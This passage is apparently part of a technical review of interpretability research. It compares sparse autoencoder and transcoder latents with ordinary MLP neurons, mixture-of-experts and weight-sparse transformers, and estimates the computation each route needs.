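The second number largely follows from the first. If each of 8,192 sparse neurons involves 20 dense ones, then each of the 1,024 dense neurons is involved with $8{,}192 \times 20 / 1{,}024 = 160$ sparse ones on average. If each sparse neuron involved only one dense neuron, that average would be eight. It is higher because each sparse neuron is spread over many dense ones, as superposition predicts.

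The weights support this account. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the vectors of the sparse neurons that each dense neuron mixed, counting larger contributors more heavily. These averages had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to the dense neuron's own vectors, against 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the matches. So a dense neuron's weights are roughly a blend of the weights of the sparse neurons it mixes.

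They also report that sparse neurons that are often active together correspond to overlapping sets of dense neurons. This is less convincing, because part of the overlap comes from the way they measured it. If two sparse neurons are always active on the same tokens, the average dense activity on those tokens is the same for both, whatever the dense layer has learned.

### Evidence from other models

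The results so far come from tiny models trained on children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that such models can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. Each AutoInterp score also covers only 100 neurons from one training run, with a single language model as the judge. Other researchers have trained larger models with some kind of hard limit, though not always on neurons or for interpretability. *Spark Transformer* (2025), for example, keeps about 8 per cent of MLP neurons active to generate text faster.

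In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) varied width and sparsity separately in models that predicted moves in chess games. Because the true state of a chess board is always known, they could find the neuron that best detected each board property and average the F1 scores. Limiting the number of active neurons usually raised the average, though the strictest limits were not always best. The gains were larger in larger models, which suggests that width and sparsity work better together and helps fill the gap left by the missing narrow model above.

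Width alone also helped in these chess models. The score was 0.53 with a width multiplier of 16, compared with 0.45 for an SAE trained on a model with a multiplier of 4. *Sparse Transformer* found only a small gain from width, but it used AutoInterp, which scores a random sample of neurons. The chess score uses only the best neuron for each property, so a wider layer has more candidates and can score higher even if most of its neurons are mixed. Similarly, in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, a wider layer had more monosemantic neurons, but they made up a smaller share of the layer.

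Yang and colleagues then turned to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which many companies already use to save computation. An MoE layer contains several separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The researchers show that this layer is equivalent to one wide MLP containing all the experts' neurons, where each neuron's activation is multiplied by the router's weight for its expert, and the weight is zero for experts the router didn't pick. An MoE layer therefore already limits how many neurons can be active, but it selects whole experts rather than individual neurons.

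Nearly all the neurons within a selected block, or expert, may still be active. In a chess model that used two of eight experts, about 4,091 neurons were active on average with GELU and only about 166 with ReLU. MoE-X combines ReLU with a router that prefers experts with few active neurons. It scored 0.84 on reconstructing the board, compared with 0.73 for a standard MoE, but its average F1 was almost the same (0.428 compared with 0.424).

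They also trained MoE-X on ordinary text, at about the size of GPT-2. A language model predicted which texts would activate each of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, with examples from the whole range of activations. The smaller MoE-X did about as well as an SAE for GPT-2 small. The larger one did better, but it had the advantage of being a bigger model than GPT-2 small. Among the results for larger models, this one comes closest to confirming *Sparse Transformer*, and the test penalizes mixed weak activations more heavily.

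Results from commercial-scale MoE models support the same conclusion. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) examined 12 existing models, some dense and some MoE. They trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, using between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron works nearly as well as 64, the concept probably has a neuron of its own. Classifiers did better with neurons from experts than with neurons from dense layers, especially when they could use only one. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts. Mixtral 8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent.

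The method favours the experts, though, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, then kept the best result from any expert in any layer. A neuron can therefore score highly for detecting a concept even if most examples of the concept go to other experts, where it is never active. Routing can also leave an expert with mostly positive examples. If 90 per cent of its tokens contain the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.95. The trend with sparser routing is interesting, but these scores probably exaggerate how monosemantic the neurons are.

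In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) limited the outputs of the MLP layer instead of its neurons. Their 19-layer model has 768 small experts in each layer. Each expert reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one of its 768 coordinates. The router picks 38 experts per token, so at most 38 coordinates change. They trained the model on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and source code.

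A language model described each coordinate from the texts where the coordinate was most active, then rated how well the description fitted new texts. Because a vague description can fit almost anything, the researchers also rated a description taken from another coordinate. If $r$ is the rating for the coordinate's own description and $q$ is the rating for the other one, both between 0 and 1, the specificity is $(r-q)/(1-q)$.

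| Units | Right description | Borrowed description | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| Wide experts | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| SAE on the dense model | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |

The correct descriptions fit about equally well in every case, but descriptions of the wide experts' coordinates no longer fit other coordinates. The model's own coordinates are about as specific as the latents of an SAE trained on the dense model, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference just includes zero.

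The standard MoE did worst in this test, but this is compatible with the findings of Herbst and colleagues, who looked at neurons inside the experts. Mankash and colleagues looked at the output, where all the selected experts of a standard MoE write to the same coordinates, so clean neurons can still add up to a mixed output. The standard MoE predicted text much better, with a loss of 2.22 against 2.417 for the wide experts and 2.452 for the dense model, though it had a third more parameters than the wide experts. Mankash and colleagues scored only one trained model of each kind and used only the texts with the strongest activations, so their result could have the same weakness as the original SoLU test.

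Performance seems to depend heavily on where the limit applies. The TopK models of Takahashi and colleagues, which have up to 24 layers and were trained on about 20 billion tokens, probably lost performance because they limit the residual stream. All the information that later layers receive from earlier ones has to pass through 64 active numbers. In *Sparse Transformer*, the limit applies only to what each MLP layer adds to the residual stream, which remains dense.

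Two changes may reduce the damage. Takahashi and colleagues found that introducing the limit gradually over the first fifth of training greatly improved convergence. Leaving the last two layers unrestricted also helped. In an eight-layer model, limiting every layer raised perplexity from 14.67 to 19.40, while limiting only the first six raised it to 16.13, which cuts the increase in loss by about two thirds.

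In return, a single unit can keep its meaning throughout the model. One of the 2,048 dimensions responds to the word "work" in nearly every layer. When the researchers increased its activation, a story that began "Once upon a time" turned into one about a power plant and its engines. They chose this unit because it looked selective, so the result shows what the best units can do but is weak evidence about typical ones.

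## How much better are learned units than the neurons already there?

Learned units are easier to interpret than ordinary neurons, but the gap is smaller than early comparisons suggested. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, an annotator could explain most latents but hardly any neurons. In larger models, the gap is much smaller if researchers keep only the few most active neurons on each token, as a dictionary does with its latents. Latents still have a clear advantage for weak activations and for narrow concepts such as particular pairs of words.

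### Treating neurons like latents

Latents are never negative and are mostly zero, while the neurons of a gated MLP can have either sign and are almost never exactly zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski remove both differences before comparing the two kinds of unit.

When $g$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so a gated neuron's activation, $\sigma(g)\,u$, is about $gu$. With $g = 3$ and $u = 3$ it is about 9, and raising both to 3.1 increases it to about 9.61. With $g = 3$ and $u = -3$ it is about −9, and raising $g$ while lowering $u$ makes it more negative. The neuron therefore responds to two directions in the residual stream. Positive activations grow along the sum of the vectors that compute $g$ and $u$, and negative activations grow along the difference between them. These directions are roughly perpendicular, so they can easily stand for unrelated things.

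Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units removes this kind of apparent polysemanticity. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates strongly in the positive direction on the English word "it" and strongly in the negative direction on Russian nouns and pronouns. The neuron looks mixed as one unit, but each half is fairly easy to describe.

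The second step, TopK, keeps only the activations with the largest absolute values for each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep between 32 and 128. A single activation threshold for the whole model would not work, because in some models activations grow about tenfold between the early and late layers.

After both steps, an MLP layer has the same form as a narrow TopK transcoder. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, which become 20,480 units. The public transcoders for that model have 262,144 latents per layer.

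### Neurons on benchmarks built for dictionaries

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran ordinary neurons through *SAEBench* as if they were latents. (The "key" in the title is a neuron's in-vector and the "value" is its out-vector.) They did not split neurons by sign, but they did test a version that keeps only the ten strongest neurons on each token. These are some of the results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

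| Units | AutoInterp | Probing | Removing a false cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The last test uses a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as gender when identifying a person's profession. The score measures how well switching off a few units corrects this.

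Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons and SAEs are about equally interpretable. The AutoInterp column supports this for strong activations, since keeping only the ten strongest neurons closes most of the gap between neurons and SAEs. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern, with 0.75 for all neurons, 0.81 for the ten strongest and 0.82 for an SAE. But when all neurons are kept, those of Gemma 2 2B score only 0.03 above neurons with random weights, while the SAE scores 0.10 above them. Ye and colleagues don't report a score for the ten strongest neurons of a random network, so some of the improvement could come simply from keeping fewer neurons.

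The rest of the evidence for equality is weaker. The ten strongest neurons do worse at probing than a random network, and they account for only 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70 per cent for the SAE. SAEs are about four times as good at removing a false cue, although Ye and colleagues warn that this score is unstable. Many of the scores also vary so widely between settings, by as much as 0.27 either way for AutoInterp, that failing to find a difference is not good evidence that there is none.

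Neurons score almost zero on absorption, better than SAEs, since lower is better. But the network with random weights also scores almost zero. Absorption occurs when a unit that represents a concept reasonably well fails to activate on some examples of it, so a low score may just mean that the units don't represent the concept well.

One of the researchers also read the ten strongest examples for each of 50 units of each kind, without knowing which kind they came from. The researcher found a clear pattern in 14 ordinary neurons, 18 neurons under the TopK limit, 15 SAE latents and 27 transcoder latents. The transcoder's lead came mostly from latents for surface patterns, such as a single word or punctuation mark. For higher-level concepts, the counts were 8, 9, 9 and 11, in the same order. These results are very different from the 2023 result, but the samples are small and leave out weak activations,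 where neurons respond to the widest mix of inputs.

### Circuits made of neurons

A researcher explaining one behaviour may not need every neuron to be monosemantic if only a few are involved. Arora and colleagues tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. For instance, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

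Each candidate circuit received two scores, faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains when every unit outside the circuit is set to its average activation. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit's own units are set to their averages instead. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the model scores the correct verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the difference disappears when all units are set to their averages. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95.

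Around 100 of the model's almost 459,000 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. Circuits made from SAE latents were no smaller at the same faithfulness. The results for two Gemma 2 models were similar.

Earlier studies found neurons much worse than latents for building circuits. Arora and colleagues identify two reasons, one of which is that those studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output as their neurons. The output's axes are not a privileged basis, and circuits built from output coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the hidden activations.

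The other reason is the method of choosing units. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's importance by changing its activation in steps and averaging the effect. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers for the current input, then calculates every unit's contribution in a single backward pass.

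A circuit's small size doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic. The neuron that responds to both "it" and Russian nouns is one of the most important in the agreement circuit, but the test sentences are all in English, so its response to Russian nouns never interferes. Some automatic descriptions of the circuit's neurons have no obvious connection to grammar. For example, the description of one neuron that helps track whether the subject is plural is about chemical production.

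Neurons can still be useful for finding the steps of a calculation. To give the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to work out "Texas" and then "Austin". Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer and sorted 23 of them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made it output the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron could make the model output the state instead of its capital. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand because they were easy to interpret, and they acknowledge that full circuits still have too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

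### Does a layer work with only its strongest neurons?

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a layer's strongest neurons can replace the whole layer. At first, keeping only these neurons in Gemma 3 4B gave a normalised error above 1, which is worse than always guessing the mean output, and changed the model's predictions a great deal.

The researchers fixed the predictions with a small correction. For each layer, they trained a linear map that takes the output $y$ of the remaining neurons and returns $W_{\text{recon}}\,y$ plus a constant. This changes the neurons' out-vectors but not the texts that activate them, so it doesn't affect how interpretable those texts are. In all the models they tested, the corrected predictions were closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, than the predictions with transcoders were.

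The corrected neurons were still much worse than transcoders at reconstructing the layer's output. The two results are compatible because later layers may not use all of the output, so errors in the unused part wouldn't affect predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

That is plausible, but the comparison favours neurons because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence and did not give the transcoders the same correction. The experiment still shows that a few dozen neurons per token carry most of a layer's contribution to the model's output. Neurons also did about as well as transcoder latents on these activations in the sort test.

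### Latents that copy neurons

Many transcoder latents are near copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each latent's in-vector and out-vector with those of every neuron in the same layer. In most transcoders the latents fell into two groups, those that resembled no single neuron and those whose two vectors both closely matched the vectors of one neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the second group "neuron features" and define them by a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both vectors. "Neuron copies" is a clearer name, since they are latents rather than features.

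Neuron copies are a minority of most dictionaries, but they are active much more often than other latents. These are their shares of all latent activations in six of the 13 public transcoders:

| Model | First half of layers (0.7) | Second half of layers (0.7) | Two thirds of the way through (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 48% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% | 74% |
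| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% | 47% |

The last column uses the looser threshold and a single layer, so its figures are higher. "About half in late layers" is a fair summary for the Gemma models but too high for some others.

In a similar comparison for Gemma 2 2B, Ye and colleagues found far fewer matches. Only 3 per cent of transcoder latents had an out-vector with a similarity above 0.9 to any neuron's, and 66 per cent had no similarity above 0.3 to any neuron's. Most of the difference between the two results comes from the stricter threshold and from counting each latent once, however often it is active. Ye and colleagues also found matched units easier to interpret. The annotator could explain 23 of 50 matched pairs but only 9 of 50 unmatched neurons.

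In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron copy was active about a third as often as its neuron, even counting the neuron as active only when it was among the 32 strongest. The transcoder therefore seems to keep a neuron's strongest activations and discard many of the weaker ones. This would explain why latents look cleaner over their full range, since the discarded activations are much of what makes neurons look mixed.

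### What do the other latents describe?

Latents that copy neurons correspond to something in the model by definition. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue from several kinds of evidence that most other latents may not.

One test compares how the transcoder and the MLP layer respond to small changes in their input. Suppose a function doubles its input and an imitation squares it. Both return 4 for an input of 2, but for 2.1 they return 4.2 and 4.41, so the imitation can match the output at one point without computing the same function. An MLP layer's response to small changes is given by its Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes with each input. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the layer's own. The latents that copy neurons achieved the same similarity alone, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05.

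The test covers only tiny changes, so a latent could still help predict the effect of a larger intervention. But the test supports the suspicion that many latents help reconstruct the output without following the layer's computation.

The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random start and counted the latents that appeared in both. The results for the same layer depended strongly on the type of transcoder:

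| Transcoder | Latents found in both | Neuron copies among them |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 latents | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| TopK, 256,000 latents | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| TopK, 1 million latents | 22,000 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 latents | 67,000 | at most 13,000 |

Enlarging the TopK transcoder from 32,000 to a million latents only about doubled the number that recurred. Most of the recurring latents were neuron copies, except in the largest transcoder. But with JumpReLU, more than 50,000 latents recurred without matching any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these latents. Such latents make it hard to argue that neuron copies are the only stable structure transcoders learn, especially since most of the public transcoders in the study use JumpReLU.

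TopK latents may be unstable partly because some of them learn little. Many of the latents that were not neuron copies still pointed close to their random starting directions at the end of training, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Two transcoders with different starting directions would then end up with different latents. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most active latents had moved much further from their starting directions.

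Arithmetic provides a more direct test. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and zeroing them reduces accuracy from about 94 to 24 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same part of the residual stream, 63 of which closely matched neurons. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 31 per cent, while removing only the 63 reduced it to 75 per cent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training. But removing the 24 along with the 63 reduced accuracy much further than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may instead be a backup that matters only when the closer matches are gone.

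### Word pairs that neurons miss

Latents are clearly better at representing narrow concepts, but on standard probing tasks, neurons did slightly better than transcoders in all eight models that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested. The few tasks on which transcoders consistently did better involved recognising particular word pairs, so the researchers built a larger test from 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors".

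For each pair, a classifier had to distinguish texts that contain both words in order from texts with only the first or only the second. It used a single unit from one of the first six layers. Neurons seemed to do well, with an average AUC of 0.988. (AUC is the chance that a text with the pair scores higher than one without it.)

But a unit can pass this test without representing the pair specifically. A neuron that responds to "security" after government-related words, and to many other things, might separate the test sentences almost perfectly. The researchers therefore checked whether the unit's strongest activation on ordinary web text was on the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, this was true for 75.6 per cent of pairs with transcoder latents and 0.0 per cent with neurons.

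The transcoder's result depends on how it was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder matched 21.7 per cent of pairs, an ordinary TopK transcoder matched 2.6 per cent, and neurons matched 0.6 per cent, although the two transcoders had similar AUCs. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure how far the model itself represents these pairs. A latent for "social security" may have learned that the words often occur together without corresponding to anything the model uses.

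Transcoders had a higher AUC in every layer tested, but the test covers only early layers, where neuron copies are usually less common and neurons may share more features. Latents can also separate mixed neurons later in a model. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy".

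One transcoder had two latents whose strongest activations were all on "red". The out-vector of the first was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' out-vectors:

$$0.68\,n_1 + 0.38\,n_2 + 0.15\,n_3 + 0.09\,n_4$$

Here $n_1$ belongs to the neuron for "red" and "transparent" and $n_2$ to the one for colours. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the latent's out-vector, compared with 0.73 for $n_1$ alone. Dictionary learning is supposed to find such combinations, but a second transcoder for the same layer only copied the three neurons, including the one that mixes "red" and "transparent".

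### A layer with nine times as many neurons

If neurons miss word pairs because a layer has too few neurons, a wider layer should do better. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same test on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 experts of 704 neurons, plus a shared expert of 2,112 neurons that is active on every token. The neurons of the 128 experts had their strongest activation on the right pair in 20.1 per cent of cases.

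The result is directly relevant to widening MLP layers because each layer is one very wide MLP with a limit on which neurons may be active. Each layer has 92,224 neurons, about nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B. The residual stream has 2,816 dimensions, so the width multiplier is about 33, compared with 4 for Gemma 3 4B. The main model in *Sparse Transformer* has nearly the same multiplier, but Google trained this large model for general use rather than for interpretability. Its neurons learned to represent some word pairs from next-token prediction alone, without a dictionary.

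The improvement can't be attributed to width alone. Only eight of the 128 experts are active on a token, so the layer is sparser as well as wider, and the two Gemma models also differ in size and training. The shared expert's neurons matched 0.9 per cent of pairs, but there are far fewer of them and they process every token. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the result preliminary. It is also well below the best transcoder's 75.6 per cent, although splitting the neurons by sign gives the layer about 70 per cent as many units as that transcoder has latents.

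Ye and colleagues compared models with different numbers of neurons per layer and found that edits meant to change one fact and leave others alone did not always work better in the models with more neurons. They suggest that more neurons would not help, but their comparison provides little evidence about raising the width multiplier to 32. They used ordinary dense models, in which the number of neurons grows roughly in step with the residual stream, so the multiplier stayed close to 4.

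Very wide layers also leave less for a transcoder to add. A layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, has 131,584 neurons, or about 263,000 units after splitting by sign, as many as a typical transcoder has latents. A perfect transcoder of that size could copy them all. The one Shabalin and Piotrowski trained represented only 25.6 per cent of the neurons, and starting its latents at the neurons' directions raised this to 44 per cent. They advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many latents as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

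## How much computation does each route need?

Learning a dictionary for one layer of a large language model can take about a thousand times less computation than making the layer equally wide before training. Most of this gap arises because a language model may train on trillions of tokens and a dictionary on billions. But a wider layer also improves the model's predictions, unlike a dictionary. Several recent designs also add neurons with little or no extra computation.

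### One layer, worked out

A hypothetical model has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and an MLP layer without gating that has 16,384 neurons, a width multiplier of 4. Each neuron has an in-vector and an out-vector of 4,096 numbers each, so the layer has $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16{,}384$, or about 0.13 billion, parameters. With 131,072 neurons, a multiplier of 32, the layer would have 1.07 billion. An SAE with 131,072 latents on the layer's output would also have 1.07 billion, because each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 4,096 numbers each.

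Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, compute the output. Two more carry the error back to earlier layers, and the last two calculate how the weight should change. The costs are then:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra width | 0.94 billion | 10 trillion | $5.6\times10^{22}$ |
| SAE | 1.07 billion | 8 billion | $5.2\times10^{19}$ |

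Bricken and colleagues used roughly eight billion activations for their one-layer model. A larger model may need more, but even with 100 billion tokens, the extra width would take almost 90 times as much computation as the SAE.

Training the SAE also requires running the language model to collect activations. If the model has 32 layers like this one, each with an attention block of ordinary size, it has about 6.4 billion parameters. Running it takes two operations per parameter per token, so 8 billion tokens require about $1.0\times10^{20}$ operations, twice as many as training the SAE itself. A single run can supply activations for all 32 layers, but storing them would take about 66 terabytes per layer at two bytes per number.

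Training dictionaries for all 32 layers would take about $1.8\times10^{21}$ operations, including the run, which is less than half a per cent of the $3.9\times10^{23}$ needed to train the original model. Widening all 32 layers would raise the computation needed to train the model to $2.2\times10^{24}$ operations, nearly six times the original.

### What the comparison leaves out

The extra width adds computation whenever anyone uses the model, as well as during training. Each widened layer adds about 1.9 billion operations per token, so after 10 trillion tokens of use, the added computation is a third of what the extra width required in training. A dictionary adds no computation to ordinary use. If someone runs it continuously to monitor a layer, its encoder adds about 1.1 billion operations per token, and its decoder adds very little because few latents are active.

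Limiting the number of active neurons reduces the computation a wide layer needs. A TopK layer has to compute every neuron's activation to find the strongest, but the out-vectors and training updates involve only the neurons that remain active. In principle, this removes half the operations when the model is in use and five sixths of them during training. The layer of 131,072 neurons would then need only about a third more operations than the original dense layer in training, though four times as many in use. The same savings apply to a TopK dictionary, so it still needs far less computation than the wide layer. In practice, ordinary GPU code often performs the multiplications by zero anyway.

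More importantly, the estimate ignores that width lowers the loss. For the small models of Korznikov and colleagues, the fitted formula implies that using eight times as many neurons lowers it by about 7.6 per cent. Some of the $5.6\times10^{22}$ operations therefore improve the model's predictions and shouldn't be counted as computation needed for interpretability. But the developer could also have lowered the loss by using those operations for more layers or more text. The drawback of width is therefore any increase in loss relative to the best ordinary model trained with the same computation.

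Only a developer training a model can choose the width of its MLP layers, so widening an existing model means training it again. Anyone who can read a finished model's activations can train a dictionary for it, even for just one layer. Each additional layer needs its own dictionary, and a new version of the model may need new ones. A dictionary worsens the model's predictions, as measured by spliced loss, only when the model is run with the dictionary's output in place of the original activations.

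### More neurons with the same number of weights

The computation a layer needs depends on its number of weights, so a layer can have more neurons without needing more computation if each has fewer connections. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested this by splitting the neurons of small classifiers. They first trained an ordinary network until it had nearly finished learning. Then they replaced each neuron with several copies and divided its input connections among them, so that no two copies shared an input. For example, a neuron with in-weights $(3, 1, 2, 4)$ could become two neurons with in-weights $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2, 4)$.

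The copies also need out-weights, which would raise the total. To prevent this, Kong and colleagues remove the smallest weights until the number of non-zero weights is the same as before the split, then continue training. In the illustrative layer, splitting every neuron eight ways would give 131,072 neurons that each read 512 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the layer would still have 0.13 billion non-zero weights.

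The simplest task has 32 on-or-off inputs in eight groups of four, and the network has to detect whether any group has all four inputs on. Each group counts as a feature. A network with eight neurons was right 78.7 per cent of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4 per cent when the split kept each group's inputs together, and to 88.7 per cent when the split was random.

Random splitting helps because it makes neurons less likely to read two whole groups. If each neuron becomes $\alpha$ copies and a group has $k$ inputs, the expected number of cases where one neuron reads all the inputs of two groups falls by a factor of about $\alpha^{2k-1}$. With two copies and groups of four, the factor is about 128. The formula overstates the benefit, since a neuron that reads one whole group and three inputs of another can still fail to distinguish them.

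Random splitting can also leave a group with no neuron that reads all of it. To keep the chance of this below $\varepsilon$ for $C$ groups, Kong and colleagues calculate that the original network needs more than

$$\alpha^{k-1}\ln(C/\varepsilon)$$

neurons. For eight groups, two copies and a 5 per cent risk, that is about 41 neurons. The network had eight. A random half of the 32 inputs contains a given group only about one time in twenty, so more than 40 per cent of the groups would have had no neuron that read all their inputs. This probably explains much of the gap between the random split and the split that kept groups together.

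The method also worked on images, but mainly in extremely narrow networks. These are the accuracies for CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, when the classifier reads the output of an existing image model and the split is random:

| Neurons before splitting | Ordinary network | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |

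The gain shrinks as the original network gets wider, as expected if splitting relieves a shortage of neurons. It is larger when the network has more to represent. With 25 neurons, random splitting added about 0.15 percentage points when there were 40 categories and about 0.9 when there were 100. A language model's layers are far wider but probably represent far more features, so these results don't show how much splitting would help there.

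Jermyn and colleagues found that random sparse connections raised the loss of their toy networks. Kong and colleagues instead chose the connections after a first stage of training, and made sure that the copies of a neuron together kept nearly all its inputs. When they let the copies' inputs overlap at random instead, the networks generally did worse, and with many copies they did worse than ordinary networks. Allowing connections to change during the second stage of training improved accuracy further.

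The evidence that the neurons became more monosemantic is weaker, because it is based on the features' capacity, and features with high capacity can still share neurons. For the task with eight groups, the features' total capacity rose from 3.9 to about 6.9 dimensions, so on average each feature had most of a dimension to itself instead of half.

Kong and colleagues also report that neurons' weight vectors became less alike, with the average cosine similarity falling from 0.29 to between 0.15 and 0.17. Splitting alone causes most of this drop. Two copies of the same neuron have a similarity of zero because they receive different inputs, and halves of two different neurons overlap on only about half of their inputs. A random two-way split would therefore roughly halve the average similarity without further training. The researchers did not examine texts or images to judge what the neurons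 responded to, and they leave transformers to future work.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied weight sparsity to whole transformers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained their models to predict Python code, and most of the models had eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, so training could change which connections existed, unlike in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues. The number of weights kept fell gradually during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one in 1,000 remained.

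They also limit activations, but only mildly, keeping about a quarter of them at each point. Stricter limits on activations eventually gave worse combinations of loss and circuit size. *Sparse Transformer* instead limited activations strictly and kept the weights dense.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it when every unit outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

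The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The two neurons and two channels of the attention head have 41 connections in total, so a researcher might be able to trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

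Another circuit led to a testable prediction. The model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The researchers confirmed this both in the complete sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description of a neuron, but the researchers chose the circuits by hand for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each.

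Some units in the quotation-mark circuit are monosemantic across all the training text, but others are not. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several units that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of units per layer while large dictionaries have millions.

Their results on width support this suggestion. When they widened a model but kept the number of non-zero weights constant, both its loss and its circuits improved. Kong and colleagues made the same change, but here it was applied to a transformer trained to predict text. Reducing the number of non-zero weights at a constant width gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. The researchers had not been able to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

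A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and to run than dense models of comparable ability. For the illustrative model with 6.4 billion parameters, that would mean at least $3.9\times10^{25}$ operations, compared with $2.2\times10^{24}$ for making every MLP layer eight times as wide without any sparsity.

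Much of this computation goes into multiplying by zero. A GPU is fastest when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Skipping the zeros therefore has to reduce the number of operations by a factor of about 16 before it is worthwhile. Gao and colleagues found that it was worthwhile only when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights were non-zero.

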